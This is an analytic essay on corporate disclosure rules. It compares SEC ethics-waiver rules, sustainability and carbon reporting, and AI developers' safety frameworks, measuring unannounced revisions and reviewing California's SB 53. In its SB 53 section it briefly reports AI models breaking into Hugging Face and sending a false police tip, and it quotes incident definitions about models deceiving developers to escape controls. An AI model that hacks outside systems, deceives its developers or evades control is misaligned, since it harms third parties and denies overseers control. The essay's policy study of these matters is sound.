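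A low count could also mean that executives rarely had conflicts of interest. Rodrigues and Stegemoller could test this because another SEC rule, Item 404, requires companies to tell shareholders, in annual proxy statements, about related-party transactions. These are deals between a company and its insiders, such as a purchase from a business that the chief executive owns. If a company's code forbade such a deal, the company should also have disclosed a waiver.

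The cross-check found 33 apparent violations of Section 406. In another 70 cases, companies avoided breaking the law only because their codes were too weak to forbid Enron-style conflicts of interest.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller believed that companies had watered these codes down. Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (2010) points out that they did not show the Act was the reason, and the codes may have been just as weak before it. Companies do have an incentive to weaken their codes, though, because rewriting a code can be easier for a company than publicising a waiver. Rodrigues had already warned of this effect in *From Loyalty to Conflict* (2009). She also thought that many officers didn't know what counted as a conflict, which would lead to missing waivers even if nobody meant to hide anything.

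### Waiving a code or applying it

Rodrigues and Stegemoller criticised companies' lawyers for evading the waiver rule and the SEC for letting them. Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, agreed with them that the rule had produced little of value, but thought Congress was mainly at fault for choosing an ambiguous word.

Many codes allow an executive to do business with the company if independent directors find the deal fair. State corporate law treats such conflicts similarly. When directors approve a deal under a code like this, it is unclear whether they have waived the code or applied it. In December 2002, a committee of the American Bar Association told the SEC that such an approval was not a waiver and asked for the rule to say so. The SEC did not address the question, and Langevoort suspects that securities lawyers quickly adopted the committee's reading. FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics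 and Sarbanes-Oxley*, a lawyers' guide from July 2003, already advised that it was "not clear" that such an approval was a waiver.

Langevoort was inclined to forgive the SEC, which had to propose this rule and several much bigger ones within 90 days and adopt them within six months. He also thought most respectable lawyers feel no duty to fill a gap that Congress and the regulator have left open. In his view, Congress could have avoided the problem by writing "approval" instead of "waiver".

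He seems right about the drafting, because the narrow reading might have excused even Enron. Two of its directors told the Senate that the board had "applied" the code to Fastow's funds rather than waived it. The papers for all three funds had explicitly asked the board for a waiver, but a company with better advice would have avoided that word.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller proposed replacing the rule with a duty to immediately disclose every related-party transaction with the three top officers. The duty would apply whatever the company's code says, so a company could not avoid it by reinterpreting or weakening the code. Langevoort doubted that any such rule would expose the worst deals, because people who steal from a company don't describe the theft accurately. But a disclosure duty at least gives investors a legal claim when the truth comes out.

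### How to measure a silent revision

Rodrigues and Stegemoller could detect missing waivers because companies had to record the same deals elsewhere. Older versions of an AI safety framework can serve as that second record. Zhu compared old and new versions to calculate a *silent revision rate*, the share of material changes that the developer's account of the revision does not identify.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, as follows:

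1. Take each commitment in the old version and find the passage in the new version that covers the same subject. Then look for commitments that are entirely new.
2. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding the wording is, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a result.
3. Record whether the developer strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added the commitment.
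4. Read the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and decide whether someone who read nothing else would know that this commitment had changed in this direction.

The last step has three possible answers. A change is *announced* if the developer says what changed. Meta stated in the changelog for its April 2026 framework that the consequence of a "high" risk rating had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A change is *partly announced* if the developer names the subject but not what happened to it. Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months, but it mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog. A change is *silent* if the developer doesn't mention the subject at all. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government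 access to its models, and in 2025 it replaced this promise with a discretionary clause on outside testing. None of the twelve items in its changelog covered the change.

Zhu calculates the rate in two ways, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a partial announcement counts:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

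Suppose a developer makes ten material changes, of which seven weaken a commitment and three strengthen one.

| Developer's account | Weakened | Strengthened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the change and its direction | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Names only the subject | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Does not mention it | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The strict rate is (3 + 3) ÷ 10 = 60%, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10 = 30%. By the strict standard, five of the seven weakenings (71%) are silent, compared with one of the three strengthenings (33%).

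### How much developers leave out

Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and left 118 unmentioned. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes those partly announced, is 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which includes only those left unmentioned, is 30% (26% to 35%).

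| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

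xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu does not report a rate for xAI, so the comparison leaves out the developer that explained its revisions least.

Longer explanations did not clearly reduce the share of silent changes. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision was more than 14,000 words long, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by the strict standard. The share tended to be lower where developers listed more separate items, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

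Zhu also found that, of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those are also counted as material changes, the share falls to slightly less than half, so the 75% does not mean that frameworks as a whole became weaker. The count also does not distinguish between a developer that drops three old promises and makes three better ones and a developer that replaces a promise to stop with a promise to write a report.

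Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). A gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.022), and it ran in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. By the lenient standard, the gap almost disappears (33% against 30%). Developers therefore left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were more likely to be vague about the weakenings they did mention. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". It deleted the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

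Zhu thinks the difference fits Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, since an organisation that displays a policy to outsiders has reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. But Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to conceal anything, and changelog writers may simply be proud of the new parts.

### How reliable the rates are

Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding. One model coded all 710 commitments first. Zhu then decided the codes for 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. The same model later coded all the commitments three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 for which any of these runs differed from the existing codes.

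The re-examination and a further review lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate depends heavily on how specific a developer must be before a mention counts.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material. Their agreement on whether the developer had announced a change was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so the disagreements mostly cancelled out.

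Zhu was the only person who coded independently, and had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. The models all came from Anthropic, one of the companies under assessment, which is a weakness. Anthropic's two revisions also account for 165 of the 392 changes, so the overall rate reflects one company's habits more than the number of developers suggests.

The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If Zhu had split one promise into three, a single omission would have counted three times. Counting by section of the framework instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu had no similar figures for other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. The safest conclusion is that readers who rely on developers' own accounts will miss, or only partly learn about, a large share of the changes.

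### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has twice weakened its commitment to pause, once silently and once openly. The first version of its policy, from 2023, committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced that passage with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. The change may have been reasonable, since the new text allowed interim measures only if they gave the same level of assurance, but Zhu found no mention of the change in a 4,710-word account.

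Anthropic's policy still contained a promise to pause training a sufficiently capable model until a stronger security standard was in place. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026 and now commits to delay development only while it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since RAND considers its highest security level "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined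 the policy's purpose.

Zhu counts the removal as announced because Anthropic said it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments". That is fairly generous, since the announcement never uses the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, was more direct in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

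Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge. GovAI's researchers worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also noted that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's promises, and that the company would still largely be assessing its own work.

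GovAI's researchers nevertheless became more positive on closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Outsiders could have this argument because Anthropic had told them enough to start it, which it had not done in 2024. Even the February 2026 account was incomplete, because Anthropic did not mention that in the same revision it had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

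### A list of every change

California and the EU already regulate revisions. In California, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year, record in a changelog how and why they changed them, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

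Zhu argues that these duties require the wrong thing. A developer can write a good justification for changing its framework without identifying most of the changes. The EU's duty to explain "how" goes further, but a developer could probably satisfy it with a line such as Microsoft's about its update cadence. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. These are too few revisions to show that the law failed, but there is no sign yet that it has helped.

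Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment, state whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment, and present the list so readers can check it against the text. This would add little work for a company whose staff have just rewritten the document.

Its weak point is the word "material", which could cause the same trouble as "waiver" did in Section 406. If the developer decides which changes are material, it can leave out a change by calling it immaterial. A *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion, removes that discretion. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest revision, which it made in February 2026. Zhu checked one redline and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's prose summaries had not properly identified.

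A redline has the opposite problem, because it shows a corrected comma as prominently as a deleted promise. In the one Zhu checked, readers also had to work out the direction of two changes for themselves. Requiring both documents would be sensible, so that readers can use the list to see where to look and the redline to find anything missing from the list.

Readers also need access to old versions. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but one replacement, by Meta in March 2025, narrowed its framework's scope so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could have received different commitments. Anthropic keeps the old versions of its main policy online, but it has withdrawn three earlier versions of the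 separate framework it wrote to comply with the law, so readers cannot check the itemised changelog in the current version.

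## What happens when disclosure becomes compulsory

California's 30-day deadline for justifying a revision is a small part of what the law now demands of AI developers. Governments require them to publish documents that the first developers wrote voluntarily, much as they earlier made voluntary sustainability reports compulsory. Researchers have tested whether such laws change what companies do as well as how much they publish, and found that in a few cases they have.

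### How a duty to report could change conduct

In their review of research on sustainability reporting, Christensen and colleagues say that governments' aims for reporting laws range from giving investors the information they need to trying to "drive change" by making companies' effects on society visible. They suspect the second aim is popular partly because a duty to disclose seems less intrusive than an order to act.

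A pure disclosure law does not order anyone to improve, so any improvement has to come from other people's reactions. Researchers call such changes *real effects*, meaning changes in what a company does as opposed to what it writes. They come about in four steps:

1. The company publishes a fact that it would rather not draw attention to.
2. An investor, customer, employee or official notices.
3. That person rewards or punishes the company, for example by selling its shares.
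4. Managers expect this reaction and change the company's conduct, so that they have something better to report.

Suppose a mining company is worth $2 billion, and its shares fall by an extra 1.4% whenever it has to tell investors about a serious danger at one of its mines. Each announcement costs the owners $28 million. A safety programme that cut the yearly chance of an announcement from 10% to 5% would save them 0.05 × $28 million = $1.4 million a year on average. Managers who care about the share price would pay up to that much more for the programme than it was already worth to them. If investors ignored the announcements, the disclosure law would not increase what managers were willing to pay.

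Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, cite the accounting researchers Hombach and Sellhorn on the conditions under which disclosure rules change what companies do. The rules must be precise and enforceable, and they must add public information or at least make it easier to find. The information must be relevant to the company's value, and managers must be able and motivated to improve the disclosed figure.

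Even then, the improvement may not be the one the government wanted. Christensen and colleagues warn that some companies may abandon controversial activities or leave a market. If a company sells its dirtiest plant to a buyer that doesn't have to report, its own emissions fall, but the plant runs as before.

### Evidence from mines, carbon and the EU directive

The most convincing evidence comes from American mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed mine owners to include injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports to the SEC. They also had to file a separate notice if they received an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. The federal mine safety agency already published all this information on its website, so the law changed only where investors would see it.

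*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the disclosure requirement reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9% relative to privately held mines, which suggests that the companies traded some productivity for safety.

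Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company filed a danger order with the SEC as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. Socially responsible investment funds reacted especially strongly. The median share-price reaction to orders filed with the SEC was 1.4 percentage points worse, the figure in the example above.

The fall in citations probably reflects better conduct by the companies, because government inspectors issue citations and a company cannot lower the number by writing a better report. The injury figures are weaker evidence, since mine operators report injuries themselves and compulsory disclosure gave them an extra reason to leave some out.

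Britain provides a second test. For financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues measured the effect using the register of the EU's emissions trading system rather than those reports. The register holds verified figures for individual power stations, steelworks and other large sites. They traced each site to its ultimate owner and added up each owner's emissions for each year from 2009 to 2018.

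They then compared the British companies with listed companies elsewhere in Europe:

effect = (change in British companies' emissions) − (change in other companies' emissions)

If British emissions had fallen by 12% and the others by 4%, for instance, the estimated effect would be a fall of 8 percentage points. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession across Europe. The actual estimated fall was about 8%. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, while profit margins showed no detectable change, which may be because the cost of cutting emissions was too small to notice. Downar and colleagues calculate that even at a very high price of €100 per tonne, a typical company in their sample could cut its emissions by a tenth for €10 million.

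As with the mines, the information was already public, but it was scattered across individual sites. More than two-thirds of the British companies had also been reporting figures to a voluntary scheme. Downar and colleagues think the company-wide total in the annual report acted as a "pillory". They name customers, employees and investors as likely sources of pressure, but emissions data can't show which of them mattered.

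The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues' *Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure?*, put it at about 18%. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated 16% for the same law, using voluntary reports and outside estimates of emissions. The published 8% is more reliable because it uses verified figures. British power producers also faced extra charges on emissions in those years, and the same law introduced other environmental reporting duties, so disclosing carbon totals may not explain the whole effect.

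The EU's 2014 directive was much broader. From 2017, it required large companies with more than 500 employees to report on environmental and social matters, but set few rules about how. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022) compared affected companies with similar American ones and found that the European companies increased their sustainability activities, starting before the requirement took effect. The increase was concentrated among companies that had previously done and reported little. This fits the idea that managers anticipate readers' reactions. But the researchers measured activity with commercial ratings, which draw heavily on what companies publish, and this makes new conduct harder to distinguish from new reporting.

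Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring pollution itself, in a study of China that Downar and colleagues describe. After China made some companies report on social responsibility, wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities where those companies operated, and the companies' accounting returns also fell.

Disclosure laws can change conduct, though the changes are modest and sometimes cost money. The evidence is strongest where outsiders had a count of something physical that did not depend on the new reports.

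### Governments can withdraw the duty

Lawmakers can also delay and narrow a disclosure law before it takes full effect. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which replaced the 2014 rules, was due to cover about 50,000 companies in stages. In 2025 the EU postponed reporting for the later groups by two years. That December, its negotiators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, which would exempt most of the companies originally covered. The European Commission had argued that the reporting burden made European companies less competitive.

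In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024. It suspended the rule a month later, after opponents challenged it in court and before any company had to report under it. In March 2025, after a change of administration, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule. California has passed its own carbon-reporting laws, which also cover private companies.

These reversals may matter even where a disclosure duty remains in force, because companies respond to the law they expect. The European companies that Fiechter and colleagues studied began to change before they had to report, but a company that expects repeal has a reason to wait.

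AI laws face similar pressure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that could cut federal funding to states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order succeeded in rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah, Texas and other states, but did not stop California, New York or Illinois. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress circulated a draft federal law that built on those three states' rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would have overridden so many state AI laws.

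### What the law requires of AI developers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which imposes three kinds of duties: developers must have certain documents, cover certain subjects in them, and take certain actions.

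| Kind of duty | What SB 53 requires of a large developer | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Publish a framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Length, format and most of the detail |
| Content | Describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use of models; summarise its risk assessments for each new model | Where the thresholds lie and which safeguards are enough |
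| Conduct | Follow its own framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers | How demanding the framework is |

The content duties mainly require developers to describe their approach. A developer must explain how it defines a dangerous capability, but may set the threshold wherever it likes. Google's three sentences on governance would probably satisfy the duty to describe "internal governance practices".

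The duty to follow the framework goes further than Section 406, which never required a company to follow its ethics code. What the state can enforce still depends on the framework's wording, because a company cannot violate a clause that only describes what it "may" do.

SB 53 is narrower than earlier proposals. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) contrasts it with SB 1047, which would have prohibited some deployments and set up a regulatory board. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

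Without audits, the state has few ways to find out whether a developer follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow coverage to late amendments. An engineer on another team who noticed the developer violating its framework would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

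New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The main difference is that Illinois requires independent audits. KPMG (2026) suggests that the similarity could make the states' rules a national standard in practice, even if Congress does nothing.

The EU regulates more conduct directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a framework and, before releasing a model, a report on its risks. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The main reader is therefore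 a regulator, who can demand more information, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its clearest result so far is more paperwork, such as the separate compliance frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote.

The most important test came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. To count as a "critical safety incident", an event must fit one of four descriptions:

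- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

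A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars can qualify only under the last description, and only if the model deceived its developer. The law is therefore poorly suited to near misses, even though a government would want to hear about them before a catastrophe.

OpenAI revealed the break-in anyway and also told the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be, because the duty to report depends on how the law defines a "serious incident".

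In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the 2024 bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The company now wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, because anyone could submit the form.

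OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. This was a change in conduct, but it followed an incident that triggered no reporting duty, so it is hard to attribute to SB 53.

Newsom also responded, ordering state agencies in September to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the state published recommendations that go well beyond disclosure. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing and wider incident reporting, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down. It could also cap the use of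 AI to design its own successors. Most of these measures would need new legislation.

Whether SB 53 has succeeded depends partly on what it was for. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and a team led by Scott Singer describe it mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. By this standard, the first year's results were mixed. Lawmakers got the evidence they needed for stronger proposals, but the most important piece came from a company that had no duty under SB 53 to report it. Singer's team itself wants California to make sure it is told enough about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, which is relevant when weighing their generally favourable view.

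John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a more market-minded institution, takes a similar position in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Hugging Face case only partly supports him, because SB 53's fixed definition of an incident is itself a detailed rule and was out of date within seven months.

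### Who would punish an AI developer

The mining law worked because bad news reached investors who could sell. Under SB 53, much of the bad news goes instead to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports and their assessments of risks from internal use. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary of incidents that doesn't name the companies.

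Some secrecy is justified because a full report might help attackers. But a customer who reads that unnamed developers had four incidents cannot tell which developer to avoid. For each incident, the state could publish the developer's name, the date and a one-line description while keeping the technical details private. A mining company's notice of a danger order already identifies the company.

Investors may not react much even if they know what a developer has disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic were unlisted when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample, so they had no public share price that could fall. There is less evidence about unlisted companies. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (2024), a study of a French reporting law, notes that researchers know very little about how to design such duties for private firms. Google and Microsoft are listed, but AI safety is a small part of what their investors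 follow.

Bad safety news can even be good publicity for an AI company, whereas a mining company doesn't gain customers by showing how dangerous its tunnels are. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, quoted in The Next Web, suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions even though the harm from those emissions falls mostly on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Catastrophic AI risks also fall mostly on outsiders, but this alone may not stop disclosure from changing what developers do. The British companies could cut emissions cheaply, however, while an AI developer that delays a model may lose its place to a rival. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off.

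Staff and governments are more likely sources of pressure. In July, more than 1,100 AI insiders signed a request asking Washington for a way to slow the race, and losing its best researchers would seriously harm a developer. Governments have already reacted to the summer's incidents. If disclosure changes AI developers' conduct, it will probably be because they expect officials to respond with stricter rules. The threat of repeal or a weak federal law therefore matters more than it did for mines.

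It will also be difficult to tell whether disclosure has worked. Suppose that a law covered six developers but not six similar ones, and that four of the covered developers improved their safety testing, compared with two of the others. That is twice the rate of improvement, but if the same six developers would have improved without the law, chance alone would put at least four of them in the covered group about 28% of the time. A real comparison would be harder because the law deliberately covers the largest developers, leaving fewer than six comparable ones outside it. The EU's rules, several alarming incidents and much more capable models also arrived at about the same time, and any of these could have led developers to improve their testing.

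Researchers could learn more by following each developer over time. For instance, they could measure how long each developer takes to report an incident after discovering it, before and after California widens its reporting duty. Developers would have to start publishing discovery dates now to make this comparison possible.

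## Standard metrics and the limits of comparison

Readers can compare how quickly two developers report incidents only if both measure from the same event. Almost every figure that companies publish needs a shared definition in the same way. Companies have largely standardised how they report greenhouse gases, but not sustainability as a whole. AI safety measures range from easy to standardise to nearly impossible.

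### What a standard measure needs

Two companies' figures are comparable if they measure the same quantity, include the same kinds of activities, and use the same calculation method and unit. Greenhouse gas accounting has rules for all four. Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which a research non-profit and a business association first published in 2001.

The quantity is a year's emissions of a fixed list of gases. The unit is the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which puts the gases on one scale according to how much they warm the planet. A tonne of methane, for example, counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The usual method is to multiply an activity by a standard factor. A company that burns a million litres of diesel, at 2.7 kilograms per litre, and leaks 10 tonnes of methane would report:

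(1,000,000 × 2.7 kg) + (10 t × 28) = 2,700 t + 280 t = 2,980 t

The boundary for emissions reporting has three parts. Scope 1 covers emissions from the company's own vehicles and plants. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat the company buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of the chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product.

Scope 1 figures are the most reliable, because a company has its own fuel bills and outsiders can sometimes check the result against a register such as the one Downar and colleagues used. Companies still have some choice about what to count. For example, a company that owns half of a refinery may count half of the refinery's emissions or, if it controls the refinery, all of them.

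Scope 3 emissions are the known weakness, because a company rarely has its suppliers' fuel bills and often estimates emissions from its spending. Suppose a carmaker buys $10 million of steel and reports 15,000 tonnes of emissions, based on an industry average of 1.5 kilograms per dollar. If it switches to steel that costs 20% more but causes half the emissions, the reported figure rises to 18,000 tonnes even though actual emissions fall. The carmaker could use the supplier's own data instead, but its method would then differ from that of a rival still using averages.

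### Why ESG ratings disagree

An ESG rating is a score for a company's environmental, social and governance performance, which a rating agency sells to investors. Agencies have not agreed on what to measure, what to include or how to calculate the score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. One agency could place a company in its top tenth while others rated it below average. Credit ratings, which all measure how likely a borrower is to default, have a correlation of about 0.99.

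Berg and colleagues distinguished three reasons why two agencies might disagree. With scope divergence, one agency considers a subject that the other ignores. With measurement divergence, both consider the subject but judge it by different indicators. With weight divergence, they differ on how much the subject should count.

In this example, an invented mining company's scores are the number of points it is above or below the average company. Its rating is the weighted sum of those scores.

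| Subject | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Worker safety | +30 × 0.5 = +15 | −10 × 0.5 = −5 |
| Water | −10 × 0.3 = −3 | −10 × 0.5 = −5 |
| Lobbying | +40 × 0.2 = +8 | Not covered |
| **Rating** | **+20** | **−10** |

Raters A and B score the company 30 points apart. Of these, 8 points come from scope, because only A covers lobbying. Another 20 come from measurement, because A judged worker safety by the company's policies and B by its court cases. The last 2 come from weight, because the raters agree about water but weight it differently.

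To do this for real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and corruption, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced each agency's ratings. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little. So if a regulator made every agency use the same formula, most of the disagreement would remain.

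Agencies disagreed even about facts that anyone can look up. The correlation between their assessments was 0.92 for whether a company had joined the UN Global Compact, a public list of companies that endorse certain principles, but only 0.59 for whether the same person was chief executive and chair of the board.

The errors also followed a pattern. An agency that scored a company well on one subject tended to score it well on others, and this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that analysts who cover a whole company may form a general impression of it. They also learned that some agencies cannot give a good score on a question the company left blank, which rewards companies for answering, much as GRI's old application levels did.

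### Standards for different readers

Some disagreement is legitimate, because readers want to know different things. Standard-setters deal with this by first deciding which readers they are writing for. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, compares the main standards in an annex to its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026).

| Standard | Main readers | What a company must report |
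|---|---|---|
| GRI | The public, including campaigners and governments | Its most significant effects on the economy, the environment and people |
| International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) | Investors and lenders | Risks and opportunities that could affect its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital |
| EU standards | Both | Both |

If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital in a country where the developer has no customers, the harm to patients could be enough to make the event reportable under GRI's approach. The developer would report it under the ISSB's approach only if it might hurt the business, for instance through lawsuits or new regulation. A catastrophic risk would probably be reportable under both, but many of the smaller incidents that give warning of one would be reportable only under GRI's.

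None of the three standards has a section on AI. A company that considers AI material has to choose what to disclose about it, so two developers could both follow GRI and publish nothing that a reader can compare.

Partnership on AI also considers system cards a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but only a secondary one for investors. These readers need different summaries, though they could use many of the same underlying facts. An insurer wants to know how large a loss could be, while a researcher wants to know how the developer ran a test.

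### Process facts, test results and risk estimates

Candidate measures for AI safety fall into three groups, and each has its own obstacle to comparison.

| Group | Examples | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Process facts | Days of testing before release; whether a named officer can stop a launch | Developers define events, roles and thresholds differently |
| Test results | Share of hacking challenges that a model solves | Tests wear out, and developers run them differently |
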